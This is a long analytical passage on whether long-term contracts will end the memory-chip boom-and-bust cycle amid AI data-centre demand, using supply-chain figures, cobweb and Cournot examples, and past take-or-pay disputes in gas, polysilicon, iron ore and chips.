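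Nvidia has a similar arrangement with neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Lenders usually want a neocloud to have a long contract with a customer before they finance a data centre. Nvidia now signs a take-or-pay commitment for part of the building's capacity, in effect promising to rent back some of the chips it sold if nobody else will. This guarantees the neocloud a minimum income, and Nvidia takes a share of any revenue above that minimum.

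### Rental prices

Rental prices fell in 2025 and rose at the start of 2026. In June 2025, AWS cut the price of some of its Nvidia servers by up to 45% for both on-demand customers and those on longer plans. In January 2026, it raised the price of short reserved blocks by about 15%. The hourly price of a server with eight H200 chips rose from $34.61 to $39.80, bringing the price per chip to about $5 an hour.

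Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so a price rise for the H200, which dates from 2024, is a sign of scarcity. However, the rise covers only one provider and one type of booking. In August 2026, Nvidia said customers were fully using its chips in every cloud it supplies. Nvidia gains when customers expect a shortage, but its order book supports the statement. Customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the following year, and it could supply only enough for 70% growth. Those forecasts may include some double ordering.

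Reserved prices are fixed for the length of the contract. If demand weakened, on-demand and spot prices would probably fall first, while cloud companies' income from reservations held up for a time. A forecaster who watched only cloud revenue would notice the change late.

### Which parts have a history of gluts

Memory has by far the longest record of gluts. Gluts elsewhere in the supply chain have been shorter or milder, partly because of who else can use the product.

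| Link | Can another buyer use the surplus? | Past gluts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | Yes | Eight downturns since 1985 |
| Advanced logic | The production line, but not the finished wafers | Mild slump in 2023 |
| CoWoS packaging | The production line, but not the finished packages | None so far |
| Rented AI chips | Yes, for most AI work | Price cuts in 2025, then a rise |

A DDR5 module from Samsung does the same job as one from Micron, since both follow the same industry standard. When one maker has a surplus and cuts its price, buyers can switch to it, so the other makers' prices fall too. Logic chips are made to order. A wafer printed with Nvidia's design is worthless to AMD, and TSMC does not start it until Nvidia has ordered it, so TSMC has no unsold chips to discount. If orders weaken, TSMC's lines stand idle and the designer holds any surplus, as Nvidia did with gaming chips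 after cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018 and again in 2022.

During the last general chip slump, TSMC's dollar revenue fell about 9% in 2023, while the memory maker Micron's fell 49% in its fiscal year. TSMC also has few rivals in advanced logic, so it doesn't need to build just to stop a competitor from taking its customers, which is one cause of overbuilding in memory. The DRAM record is therefore a poor guide to how far logic prices could fall. TSMC could still build too much, though, because plants are slow to build and have high sunk costs, and designers who want to secure capacity may overstate their needs.

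Packaging has too short a history to judge. The shortage that Epoch AI found in late 2024 eased during 2025, which suggests that packaging capacity can grow much faster than DRAM capacity. Packaging could also quickly be in surplus if chip orders fell.

HBM is less interchangeable than ordinary DRAM but more so than logic. Chip designers have to test each maker's stacks before using them, and Micron expects custom designs to begin with HBM4E. A surplus of custom HBM would be harder to resell than a surplus of DDR5, but makers could shift wafer capacity back to ordinary DRAM, which would add to any glut there.

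### From Anthropic's revenue to the memory makers

Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft shows how these commitments connect. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure (Fortune, 2025). It can pay if it sells enough use of its Claude models or keeps raising money from investors. Microsoft must have the chips ready before most of those payments arrive. Azure is one of the clouds already running Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). To deliver those systems, Nvidia has signed multiyear memory contracts, and the memory makers have started building fabs and ordered machines. Micron broke ground in January 2026 on a $100 billion project in New York, which it expects to produce wafers from the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce.

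Memory makers receive only a small fraction of what an AI data centre costs, even after recent price rises. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a modern AI data centre at about $60 billion per gigawatt, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin is roughly 75%, so it spends about $10 billion making the equipment. If memory makes up 63% of that, as Epoch AI estimated for chip component costs at the end of 2025, the memory makers receive about $6 billion. Recent price rises have probably increased that amount.

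This is some comfort to memory makers, because a cloud company is unlikely to leave a $60 billion building short of $6 billion of memory. But demand for the building's computing power could fall short. If Anthropic's sales disappoint and it can't pay in full, for example, Microsoft would still have the chips and could try to rent them to someone else, but it might order fewer the next year. Nvidia would lose those sales and still owe the memory makers for the volumes it had promised to buy. The memory makers would have Nvidia's commitments, but they would also have built fabs for demand that had not appeared.

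Anthropic's suppliers are also paying for some of its purchases. In the same deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, together as much as half of what Anthropic promised to spend on Azure. Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's own money comes back to it as revenue and makes demand look stronger than it is. Nvidia acknowledged the criticism in August, and Kress answered that the developers' usage is growing very fast and that Nvidia could redeploy the chips to other customers if a developer failed. The redeployment argument holds if one developer fails, but it is much weaker if demand falls across the industry, because the other customers would then have spare chips too.

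In June 2026 Anthropic also signed an agreement with Micron for memory and storage, bypassing the companies between them in the supply chain. Micron now deals directly with a developer whose ability to pay depends on rapid growth.

### The same few buyers

These commitments come from only a few companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent computing power to the AI developers and buy chips from Nvidia. They and Meta are also the presumed first customers for Samsung's long-term memory contracts. Nvidia depends on AI data centres for about 93% of its sales, according to Blackwood. A memory maker's contracts with Nvidia and Microsoft therefore depend on the same spending on AI, though they may look like separate sources of demand.

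Nvidia says about half of its data-centre business comes from customers other than the hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). In the July quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion and everyone else for $40 billion. The second group includes governments, manufacturers and banks, whose budgets don't depend on AI developers. It also includes the neoclouds, and Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said that hyperscalers were renting from them to add to their own capacity. Some of the $40 billion therefore comes indirectly from the hyperscalers.

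The AI developers are the least secure part of the chain. Nvidia expects the developers it supports with its own balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business in the coming year. AI developers rely heavily on investors as well as customers. About a third of all venture funding worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 went to Anthropic, according to CFO Dive. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculated that the average time Nvidia takes to collect a bill rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, and argued that Nvidia was helping to finance smaller buyers. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, attributed the increase to large purchases by financially strong customers. If Kress is right, the longer terms are a much smaller risk.

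However, several of the buyers are among the most profitable companies in the world. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, so six quarters of profit at that rate would cover all $390 billion of its supply commitments. It expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, and it reports that their revenue growth is accelerating and their margins are widening. Nvidia says that, apart from the developers it is supporting, its computing equipment will go to companies with investment-grade credit ratings, which indicate a low risk of default, or to customers those companies back.

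That is a strong reason to expect the largest buyers to pay for the memory they have promised to take, but a weaker reason to expect their orders to keep growing, because a profitable company can cut its investment as easily as a struggling one. Part of the evidence for the hyperscalers' strength is also the orders they have received from AI developers. Nvidia puts the cloud companies' backlog, the services that customers have ordered but not yet received, at more than $2 trillion. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with Microsoft and Amazon, at their original value, would make up about 14% of that.

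## Whether contracts remove the causes of the cycle

Memory makers say long contracts are ending the industry's cycle. In October 2026 SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told investors that the change in the structure of the business mattered more than its record profit, as 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화"*. Samsung blames past cycles on swings in consumer demand and expects long-term orders to make its business steadier.

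The argument runs as follows:

1. Contracts tell makers years ahead how much memory their customers will buy.
2. Makers build only enough capacity to meet those commitments.
3. If demand weakens anyway, price floors stop prices from collapsing.
4. So makers do not overbuild, and no deep glut follows.

### The makers' case

Contracts stop several makers from counting on the same customer. Suppose demand will grow by 60 units, and each of three makers expects to win half of the growth. Each builds 30 units of capacity, so the industry adds 90 units to serve 60. Now suppose buyers commit to 40 of the 60 units in advance. No maker can count on an order that a rival has signed, so the makers build 40 units for those buyers. If each still expects to win half of the remaining 20, they build 30 more in total. The surplus is then 10 units instead of 30.

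Take-or-pay clauses also make double ordering expensive, because a buyer that ordered its full requirement from each of three makers would have to pay all three. Customers could cancel orders under similar deals reached around 2019, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes Long-Term Memory Deals with Google, Microsoft* (2026).

Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that long-term contracts usually covered 20–30% of the market between 2023 and 2025, and they expect the new ones to cover 50–70%, according to *详解存储长协* (研外之意, 2026). They also found that Samsung and SK hynix held two to four weeks of inventory in mid-2026, compared with more than ten weeks before earlier downturns. The mid-2026 figure excludes any memory that buyers have stockpiled.

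Some analysts accept at least part of the argument. TechInsights thinks long-term agreements could make DRAM less volatile and expects makers' operating margins to settle above their past average.

### What the contracts reveal about demand

A contract shows how much memory a buyer has promised to pay for, which may differ from how much it will use. The promised amount is also smaller than some headlines suggest. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company's claim that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 includes orders still under negotiation, as 박 (2026) explains in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*.

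SK hynix told investors that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Requests like these don't prove a shortage. If buyers together needed exactly what the three HBM makers could produce, and each buyer asked every maker for its full requirement, total requests would be three times supply.

Customers' chip designs are better evidence of demand than their requests for memory, which they can inflate without giving anything up. Some customers are considering HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, which SK hynix interprets as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply. Each chip would then have less memory.

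Signed commitments are more reliable than requests, but the price terms can still encourage buyers to reserve too much. The server module in the earlier example has an assumed floor of $700 and a ceiling of $1,500. If the market price doubles to $3,000, a buyer with one extra module under contract gains $1,500. If the price falls to $375, the buyer loses $325. If these are the only two outcomes and the buyer can use or resell the module freely, reserving it is profitable on average when the chance of a doubling is above about 18% (325 ÷ 1,825). A buyer that fears a shortage could easily think the chance is higher than that.

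According to Bank of America research cited by 研外之意, Samsung's contracts limit price falls to 5% a quarter but don't limit rises. A customer that reserves an extra module under such a contract is guaranteed supply but gets no discount if prices jump.

Makers also limit over-reservation by refusing some orders. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*, Samsung says existing customers have asked for more volume and that it has little to spare. Total commitments are therefore probably below what buyers now expect to use. They could still be too high if the buyers are all wrong about AI demand, because a contract is based on the customer's forecast and doesn't make it more accurate.

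### Whether makers build only for committed customers

The makers' plans contradict this premise. SK hynix intends to keep about half of its capacity under contract and use the rest to respond to the market. Samsung aims to have 60–70% of its capacity under contract in 2030. So these two companies plan to build 30–50% of their capacity without committed buyers, partly because uncontracted memory sells at the full market price in a shortage.

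All three makers are also raising investment at the same time. Samsung plans to spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip business in 2026 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*). That is about 62% more than in 2025, although the total includes logic factories. Micron spent about $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and planned about $27 billion for fiscal 2026. It expects to spend more than $10 billion in every quarter of fiscal 2027. SK hynix says it will spend much more in 2027 than in 2026.

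High prices would have led to much of this spending anyway, but the contracts probably add to it. Micron's chief executive said the agreements give the company "greater confidence" in its capital spending, according to Platform Aeronaut. TrendForce reported that manufacturers would be less hesitant to invest if they knew more about future demand.

A price floor can make a fab worth building when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a new fab's output costs $10 a unit, and the price will be either $14 or $5 with equal probability. The average price is $9.50, so the maker doesn't build. If customers contract for half the output with a floor of $9, that half sells for $14 or $9, an average of $11.50, and the average for the whole fab rises to $10.50. The maker then builds, and if demand turns out weak, the uncontracted half adds to the glut.

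Prepayments matter less than minimum prices for now. TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* (2026) says suppliers use both to fund expansion. But Micron took in $25.4 billion from its operations in the quarter to May 2026 and spent $7.1 billion on capital investment, so it could have paid for its fabs without prepayments. Prepayments would help more in a slump, if suppliers hadn't already spent or returned them.

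The makers' best reply is that they can't overbuild quickly even if they want to. New fabs need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. Micron attributes the lack of cleanrooms to slow construction, permits, electricity supply and a shortage of skilled workers. SK hynix adds that more fabs don't necessarily mean more supply, because HBM and newer processes need more production steps and equipment.

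This is convincing until about 2028 and less so afterwards, because the makers are spending heavily to remove the limit. Micron expects the first wafers from one Idaho fab in mid-2027 and from a second in late 2028. More than half of the increase in its fiscal 2027 spending is for construction.

SK hynix also plans to avoid a glut by building the shells of new fabs early, opening their cleanrooms in phases and installing machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This is closer to the small adjustments that Austin Wright found could stabilise a market. Building the shells early also shortens the delay between a price rise and new output. In Kalouptsidi's study of shipping, shorter delays steadied prices but made investment more volatile. If all three makers have empty shells during the next shortage, they could fill them at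 the same time.

The contracts don't restrain other makers, so a cloud company's promise to buy from Samsung doesn't stop a Chinese maker from building fabs. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) links to a report that China's planned fab expansion may weigh on DRAM contract prices, with most of the capacity due within two years.

### Why selling in advance can raise output

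*Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) gives another reason to doubt that contracts hold back production. It shows that a few large producers can end up producing more when they sell part of their output in advance at a fixed price. Its main example has two producers, but the reasoning also works with three.

Suppose three makers can each produce memory for $20 a unit in the market from the cobweb example, where buyers want 120 − 2P units. With no advance sales, each maker produces 20 units, and the price is $30. One more unit would earn a maker $10 but lower the price of its other 20 units by 50 cents each, which cancels the gain, so no maker produces more.

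If the maker has already sold 16 of its 20 units at a fixed price, the lower price costs it only 50 cents on each of the other four, or $2, so the extra unit is worth producing. A maker that sells ahead takes sales from its rivals, so all three do it. In the model, each sells 16 units in advance and produces 24. Total output rises from 60 to 72, the price falls from $30 to $24, and each maker's profit drops from $200 to $96.

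The result depends on fixed contract prices. Micron's largest contracts let the price move between a floor and a ceiling, so within that range a fall in the market price also lowers Micron's income from them. These contracts give Micron an incentive to produce more only when the market price is outside the range. DRAM prices are probably already above the ceilings in Micron's first contracts, but makers are producing all they can, so any effect would be on decisions about new fabs.

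Extra output would be good for buyers and doesn't by itself cause a cycle. But makers with many fixed-price contracts would limit output less than three firms with no contracts would.

### What a price floor protects

A price floor protects the maker's income from its contracts, but the open-market price can still collapse. If Samsung's contract prices can fall by at most 5% a quarter, they can fall by about 19% in a year. Micron's DRAM price fell by more than half in fiscal 2009. If the open-market price halved in a year, a Samsung customer whose contract started at the market price would pay about 63% more than the new market price (81.45 ÷ 50 = 1.63). The customer would have a strong incentive to escape the contract, and whether contracts survive depends on how buyers behave in a downturn.

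Floors also make it harder for makers to end a glut. Makers have to deliver what customers have committed to take, so any production cut falls on the rest of their output. Micron cut the number of wafers it started by nearly 30% in 2023. A maker with 65% of its output under contract could match that only by cutting its uncontracted output by 86%.

Price floors help protect investment, because a maker that still earns a good price on most of its output can keep building fabs through a slump. That continued investment matters more for the later supply of AI chips than the price of memory does, and it is the strongest reason to expect the contracts to make supply steadier.

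### Contracts that end together

Most of Micron's agreements outside the car industry end in late 2030, and other makers signed five-year contracts at about the same time. If long contracts cover about half of the world's DRAM and all expire together, buyers and makers would have to renegotiate half the market at once. If the same contracts ended evenly over five years, only about a tenth of the market would be renegotiated each year.

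Samsung's rolling renewal avoids a single end date, and customers have asked for longer extensions than Samsung expected. SK hynix is also discussing extensions with some customers.

But buyers don't have to extend, and many are likely to stop at once when demand weakens. Rolling renewal still gives about four years' warning. Samsung says a new fab takes more than three years to start production (董, 2026, *三星电话会*), so it would have time to cancel fabs it hadn't started. Micron will have little such warning in 2028, when it decides what to build for 2031, unless more customers extend.

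The warning could itself disrupt supply. If many customers refused to extend their contracts in the same year, makers might cut spending on fabs years before they lost any sales.

### The cobweb example with half the market under contract

Contracts make the market less responsive to price, which can shrink or enlarge the swings. In the original cobweb example, buyers want 120 − 2P units at price P, and growers produce 15 + 1.5 × last season's P. The equilibrium is 60 units at a price of 30, and each swing is 0.75 times the size of the last.

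Now suppose half of the buyers have contracted to buy 30 units whatever the price. The other half buy 60 − P units on the open market, so a one-dollar price increase reduces purchases by one unit instead of two. The outcome depends on how makers plan the rest of their output.

- Makers may respond half as strongly as before, and supply the open market with 7.5 + 0.75P units. The ratio of the supply slope to the demand slope is still 0.75, so the swings fade at the same rate as before.
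- They may still expand their total output by 1.5 units for every dollar on the open-market price. The ratio rises to 1.5, and the swings grow.
- They may supply a fixed 30 units to the open market and add capacity only when customers sign contracts for it. The ratio is zero, so the price returns to 30 after one season.

The table shows what happens after an accident destroys four units of output, if makers still deliver everything they have promised to contract customers.

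| Season | No contracts | Contracts, makers respond half as strongly | Contracts, makers respond as before | Contracts, makers build only for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.00 | 34.00 | 34.00 | 34.00 |
| 2 | 28.50 | 27.00 | 24.00 | 30.00 |
| 3 | 31.13 | 32.25 | 39.00 | 30.00 |
| 4 | 29.16 | 28.31 | 16.50 | 30.00 |
| 5 | 30.63 | 31.27 | 50.25 | 30.00 |

With contracts, the accident raises the open-market price by four dollars rather than two, because only half of the buyers remain in that market to absorb the loss. Even when makers respond half as strongly, the open market swings twice as widely as without contracts. Contract customers receive their 30 units every season in all three cases.

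As buyers commit to more memory under contract, makers have to respond less to price for the swings to fade. If contracts covered 65% of the market, a one-dollar price increase would reduce open-market purchases by only 0.7 units, so the swings would fade only if makers' response fell from 1.5 units to less than 0.7.

Until about 2028, a shortage of cleanrooms will keep makers close to the third case. After that they could move towards the second, since they plan to leave a third to a half of their capacity free to follow the market. Muth's objection still applies, because makers that forecast prices correctly would avoid the swings. Contracts may help them make better forecasts, but the uncontracted part of the market will be the hardest to predict.

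### Buyers without contracts

When part of the market can't adjust, the rest has to adjust more. If contracts cover 65% of sales and total demand falls by 15%, the whole drop comes out of the other 35%, which shrinks by 43% (15 ÷ 35). The table shows the same calculation for other levels of coverage, and how far uncontracted output would have to fall to reduce total output by 30%.

| Share of sales under contract | Drop in the rest if total demand falls 15% | Cut in the rest needed to lower total output by 30% |
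|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 35% | 23% | 46% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 65% | 43% | 86% |
| 70% | 50% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that contract customers take everything they have promised to buy. If they resold what they didn't need, the surplus would reach the open market anyway.

In late 2026 the same thing is happening in reverse, with a shortage instead of weak demand. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect the supply of DRAM from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. The forecast makes sense if it refers to the supply left for buyers without long contracts. It is unlikely to describe the makers' total output, since Samsung's DRAM shipments grew in the third quarter and Micron expected the industry to ship over 20% more bits of DRAM in 2026 than in 2025.

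Cuts of that size would require a large shift of supply to contract customers. If total output stayed the same and their share rose from 50% to 65%, everyone else would get 30% less. If it rose to 75%, everyone else would get 50% less. New contracts could plausibly shift some supply as deliveries begin, but moving 15–25% of world output within three quarters would be very fast, so the upper end of the forecast may be exaggerated or apply only to some products.

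Companies with the lowest supply priority are the most exposed. TrendForce says North American cloud companies get priority, followed by Chinese firms and consumer electronics brands, whose finances suppliers check closely. Companies that assemble memory modules from other firms' chips are also vulnerable. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 as makers keep signing long-term agreements, and cites the general manager of Team Group, a module company.

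Samsung says phone, car and network equipment makers have now joined the cloud companies in asking for contracts. EconoTimes also links to a Korean press report that Apple is close to a multiyear DRAM agreement with Samsung, starting in 2027. Each new contract protects one more buyer and leaves a smaller open market to absorb the next shock. But in a glut, buyers without contracts would be the first to get cheap memory.

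### Price forecasts for 2027 and 2028

TrendForce expects the price of general-purpose DRAM to keep rising through the first half of 2027 and then nearly level off. The last column shows the prices its forecasts imply, with the third quarter of 2026 set at 100.

| Quarter | Forecast change | Implied price level |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | +10–15% | 110–115 |
| First quarter of 2027 | +5–10% | 116–127 |
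| Second quarter of 2027 | +3–8% | 119–137 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | +0–5% | 119–143 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | +0–5% | 119–151 |

Counterpoint, another research firm, also expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Both firms expect prices to level off well above the record levels of 2026, so neither is forecasting a glut.

These forecasts seem to conflict with Samsung's expectation, which Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung*, that the shortage will be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Supply may begin to catch up, or contract ceilings and the limits on what phone and PC makers can pay may hold prices down even though memory is scarce. Han's account of slowing price growth and worsening shortages in the fourth quarter of 2026 supports the second explanation. Because so much volume is under ceilings, the average price has become a weaker measure of scarcity.

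Forecasts for 2028 are less specific. TechInsights expects the three big makers to generate $1.3 trillion of free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It expects about $300 billion of that in 2026, which implies an average of about $500 billion in each of the next two years and no price collapse. Micron expects supply to improve gradually in 2028. Samsung expects it to stay tight that year, and SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.

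The makers have an interest in predicting scarcity, and professional forecasters have missed turning points before, as iSuppli did in 2008. The timing also calls for caution, because most fabs started in 2026 will begin production in 2029 or 2030, as Micron's agreements near their end. Of these forecasts, only SK hynix's extends that far.

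## Whether long-term contracts hold when prices fall

Price floors and take-or-pay clauses help a memory maker only if its customers keep paying when they could buy the same chips for less elsewhere. Buyers in several other industries have signed long contracts during a shortage and then seen prices fall. Courts ordered some to pay, many more negotiated easier terms, and others went bankrupt before the seller could collect.

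### Gas pipelines in the 1980s

Federal price controls left US interstate gas pipeline companies short of gas in the 1970s. When Congress began to lift the controls in 1978, the companies signed long contracts at high prices to secure supply. *Lenape Resources Corporation v. Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company* (1997), a law-journal article on a later lawsuit, describes the usual terms. A producer offered up to all the gas a well or field could deliver, and the pipeline company had to take an agreed amount or pay for it anyway.

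Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, argue that a take-or-pay clause can serve both buyer and seller, because it gives the buyer a reason to keep its promise unless breaking it would save the buyer more than it would cost the seller. But the remaining price controls pushed these obligations above the efficient level, because pipelines that could not legally offer a higher price competed by promising to take or pay for more gas.

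Then demand weakened. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average price at the well fell 37%, from $2.66 per thousand cubic feet in 1984 to $1.67 in 1987. That average includes old, cheap gas, so the most expensive contracts were much further above the market price. In 1984 the federal regulator, FERC, freed local gas companies from most of their obligations to buy from the pipelines. These companies could now switch to cheaper gas, while the pipelines still owed the producers under their contracts.

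*The Natural Gas Industry* (Ross, Marsh & Foster, 1987) puts the pipelines' take-or-pay obligations at $6.78 billion in May 1987. A trade forecast that August put them at $11.7 billion by the end of the year. In the appeals court opinion *Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation*, Williams blamed changed market conditions, which had left the pipelines bound to buy at the old prices.

Some pipelines refused to pay. In 1983 Tennessee Gas Pipeline announced an "emergency" policy of taking less gas, and paying less for it, than its contracts required. Producers sued, and courts often upheld the contracts. In the Lenape case, Tennessee argued that commercial law limited how much extra gas it had to buy when the producers expanded their output. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1996.

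Most disputes ended in a settlement for less than the full debt. FERC had expected this because it assumed that market pressure would push producers and pipelines to renegotiate, according to *Take-or-pay provisions in natural gas contracts*. Oil & Gas Journal's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* reports a survey of 24 pipelines that carried 91% of US deliveries. Between April and September 1989, these pipelines settled obligations at an average of 37 cents on the dollar. Producers could sell the released gas to someone else, so they lost less than the remaining 63 cents on each dollar.

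FERC divided the cost of the settlements between the pipelines' shareholders and gas consumers. Under a 1987 order, a pipeline that absorbed between a quarter and half of its settlement costs could charge its customers an equal amount and recover the rest through a surcharge on the gas it carried. FERC based each customer's share on how much that customer had cut its purchases in the past. An appeals court ruled this method unlawful, as the US Justice Department (1989) explained in a brief to the Supreme Court.

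The contracts were still causing losses a decade after the first refusals. Columbia Gas Transmission went bankrupt in 1991 because of its above-market contracts, and its producers became creditors. GAO (1993), Congress's auditor, reported that new competition rules would cost the pipelines about $4.8 billion, and that the largest part would be spent on ending or changing gas contracts.

Natural gas contracts are an imperfect guide to memory contracts because gas prices were regulated. In *Regulation and long-term contracting in US natural gas markets*, Hubbard and Weiner modelled one buyer and one seller and found that take-or-pay clauses tend to appear wherever the future is uncertain, with or without regulation. They also found that lifting price controls in stages can make contracts harder to adjust. No regulator sets memory prices, so memory contracts should not have that problem.

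### Polysilicon after 2008

Solar panels and computer chips both start from polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. Demand for panels outgrew the supply of polysilicon in the mid-2000s, and the spot price passed $400 a kilogram in 2008. Panel makers agreed to buy fixed quantities at fixed prices, often for ten years, and paid partly in advance. New plants then opened, many of them in China, and by the end of 2012 the spot price was below $20.

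Hemlock Semiconductor, a producer in Michigan, had contracts running to 2019 with a German subsidiary of the panel maker SolarWorld. Hemlock granted a temporary price cut but refused to extend it when SolarWorld asked, and sued in 2013. SolarWorld argued that Chinese subsidies had transformed the market, that European competition law made the contracts illegal, and that the damages Hemlock claimed were a penalty. In 2016 a federal court awarded Hemlock $585 million in damages and about $208 million in interest. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the award in August 2017.

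Hemlock won the case, but the award was nearly as large as the SolarWorld group's 2016 revenue, and the parent company had already filed for insolvency in May 2017. Hemlock had to wait for its money alongside SolarWorld's other creditors.

Buyers with more money were less likely to get out of their contracts. Kyocera, a large Japanese electronics company, also had a long contract with Hemlock, and argued that the price collapse was force majeure, an outside event that excuses a party from its obligations. A Michigan appeals court rejected this argument in 2015. Kyocera settled in 2018 and took a charge of about 50 billion yen, or roughly $450 million.

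Other sellers accepted small payments to end their contracts. In 2006 the Chinese panel maker Suntech agreed to buy silicon wafers worth $5–6 billion over ten years from MEMC, an American company. The two companies ended the agreement in 2011, about halfway through its term, for $120 million, or about 2% of its original value. MEMC already held $53 million of that as a deposit. MEMC was probably right to accept the settlement, because Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013.

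Hemlock also lost money on its new capacity. During the shortage it began building a polysilicon plant in Tennessee, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, and closed it in 2014 without starting commercial production. Its contracts gave it a claim against its customers but couldn't make the new plant worth running.

### Iron ore and the end of the yearly price

Iron ore contracts fixed the tonnage for several years but the price for only one. Each year the big miners (Vale, Rio Tinto and BHP) negotiated a price with a few leading steelmakers, and the rest of the industry adopted it as the benchmark.

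In 2008 Rio Tinto won increases of 80–97% in its iron ore contract prices from Chinese mills. Within months the financial crisis cut the spot price of ore delivered to China from nearly $200 a tonne to below $70. Many Chinese mills delayed or refused contracted cargoes and bought on the spot market instead, so the miners had to find other buyers at lower prices. In 2009 Japanese mills agreed to a cut of about a third in the benchmark price, while Chinese negotiators held out for a larger cut and never agreed a price for the year.

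Spot prices soon rose above the yearly benchmark, and the miners wanted to abandon it. In 2010 they replaced it with quarterly prices based on spot indexes. Late in 2011 the spot price dropped sharply below the quarterly price, and Chinese mills again pressed to pay the current price. Pricing periods became shorter and shorter.

Price commitments failed both when prices rose and when they fell, while the long-term tonnage agreements largely survived. In late 2026, DRAM prices have probably passed the ceilings in Micron's first contracts, so Micron, rather than its customers, would now gain by getting out of them. Micron cannot easily cancel, but it can move its output to newer products, whose prices it has yet to negotiate.

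### Chip contracts in the last two downturns

Few memory sales were under long agreements before the 2018–19 downturn. Micron told investors in late 2021 that yearly volume agreements covered more than 75% of its revenue, up from about 10% five years earlier. The 2022–23 downturn was therefore the first real test of these agreements, and they failed. Micron's revenue fell 49% in fiscal 2023 because the agreements left prices open and let customers take less than they had forecast.

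Micron had already announced a stronger agreement in May 2022, a three-year trial with one large customer that was intended to make prices steadier. It was worth more than $500 million a year, or about 2% of Micron's revenue, so it could not have changed the result much.

Foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies, signed stricter contracts during the shortage of 2021–22. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, listed agreements worth about $19.5 billion in the prospectus for its 2021 share sale, with about $2.5 billion in advance payments and contributions to its investment. When its customers needed fewer wafers in 2023, some paid for capacity they did not use, and others got more time to take what they had ordered.

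GlobalFoundries' revenue fell 9% in 2023, to $7.4 billion, while Micron's fell 49%. The contracts may have had little to do with GlobalFoundries' smaller decline, because foundry prices did not collapse that year and TSMC's revenue also fell 9%.

Buyers paid to leave some foundry contracts. In the second quarter of 2023, Himax, a Taiwanese company that designs display chips, ended several expensive capacity agreements early. The cost was the main reason its gross margin fell from 28.1% to 21.7% in one quarter.

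Makers of blank silicon wafers had multi-year contracts too, and many of their customers asked to postpone deliveries. Siltronic, a German wafer maker, reported that its sales fell 16% in 2023, to about €1.5 billion, mainly because customers took fewer wafers. Postponement protects the seller's total income over the contract if the customer eventually catches up, but it does little for income during the slump.

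### How the 2026 terms compare

The new memory contracts close some of the gaps that let earlier buyers out.

| What went wrong before | Where | 2026 term that addresses it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers took less without paying | Memory, 2022–23 | Take-or-pay, and no cancellation clause at Micron | Sellers may choose to renegotiate |
| The contract price ended up far above the market | Gas, polysilicon, iron ore | The price can fall as far as the floor | The same gap opens below the floor |
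| The seller could expand the volume | Gas | A set volume for each year | Little |
| The buyer ran out of money | SolarWorld, Columbia, Qimonda | Deposits and letters of credit | They cover about a fifth of minimum purchases at Micron |
| The buyer's own customers left | Gas pipelines | None | Cloud companies and Nvidia depend on AI developers |

The deposits reduce what a customer gains by walking away. On the server module with an assumed floor of $700, Micron's security of about 21% comes to about $150. A customer that stopped buying and lost its deposit would save money only if the market price fell below about $550, 63% under the $1,500 ceiling, and Micron failed to recover its remaining losses in court.

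Prices have fallen that far before, though it took two years. Micron's DRAM price fell 76% over fiscal 2008 and 2009. The same fall from $1,500 would leave the module at about $350.

If Micron kept all the security until customers had made half of their minimum purchases, the security would equal about 43% of the remaining purchases, and a customer would gain by leaving only if the price fell below about $400. But Micron returns most of the cash in the second half of each agreement, so the protection from deposits in 2029 and 2030 depends on how quickly it does so.

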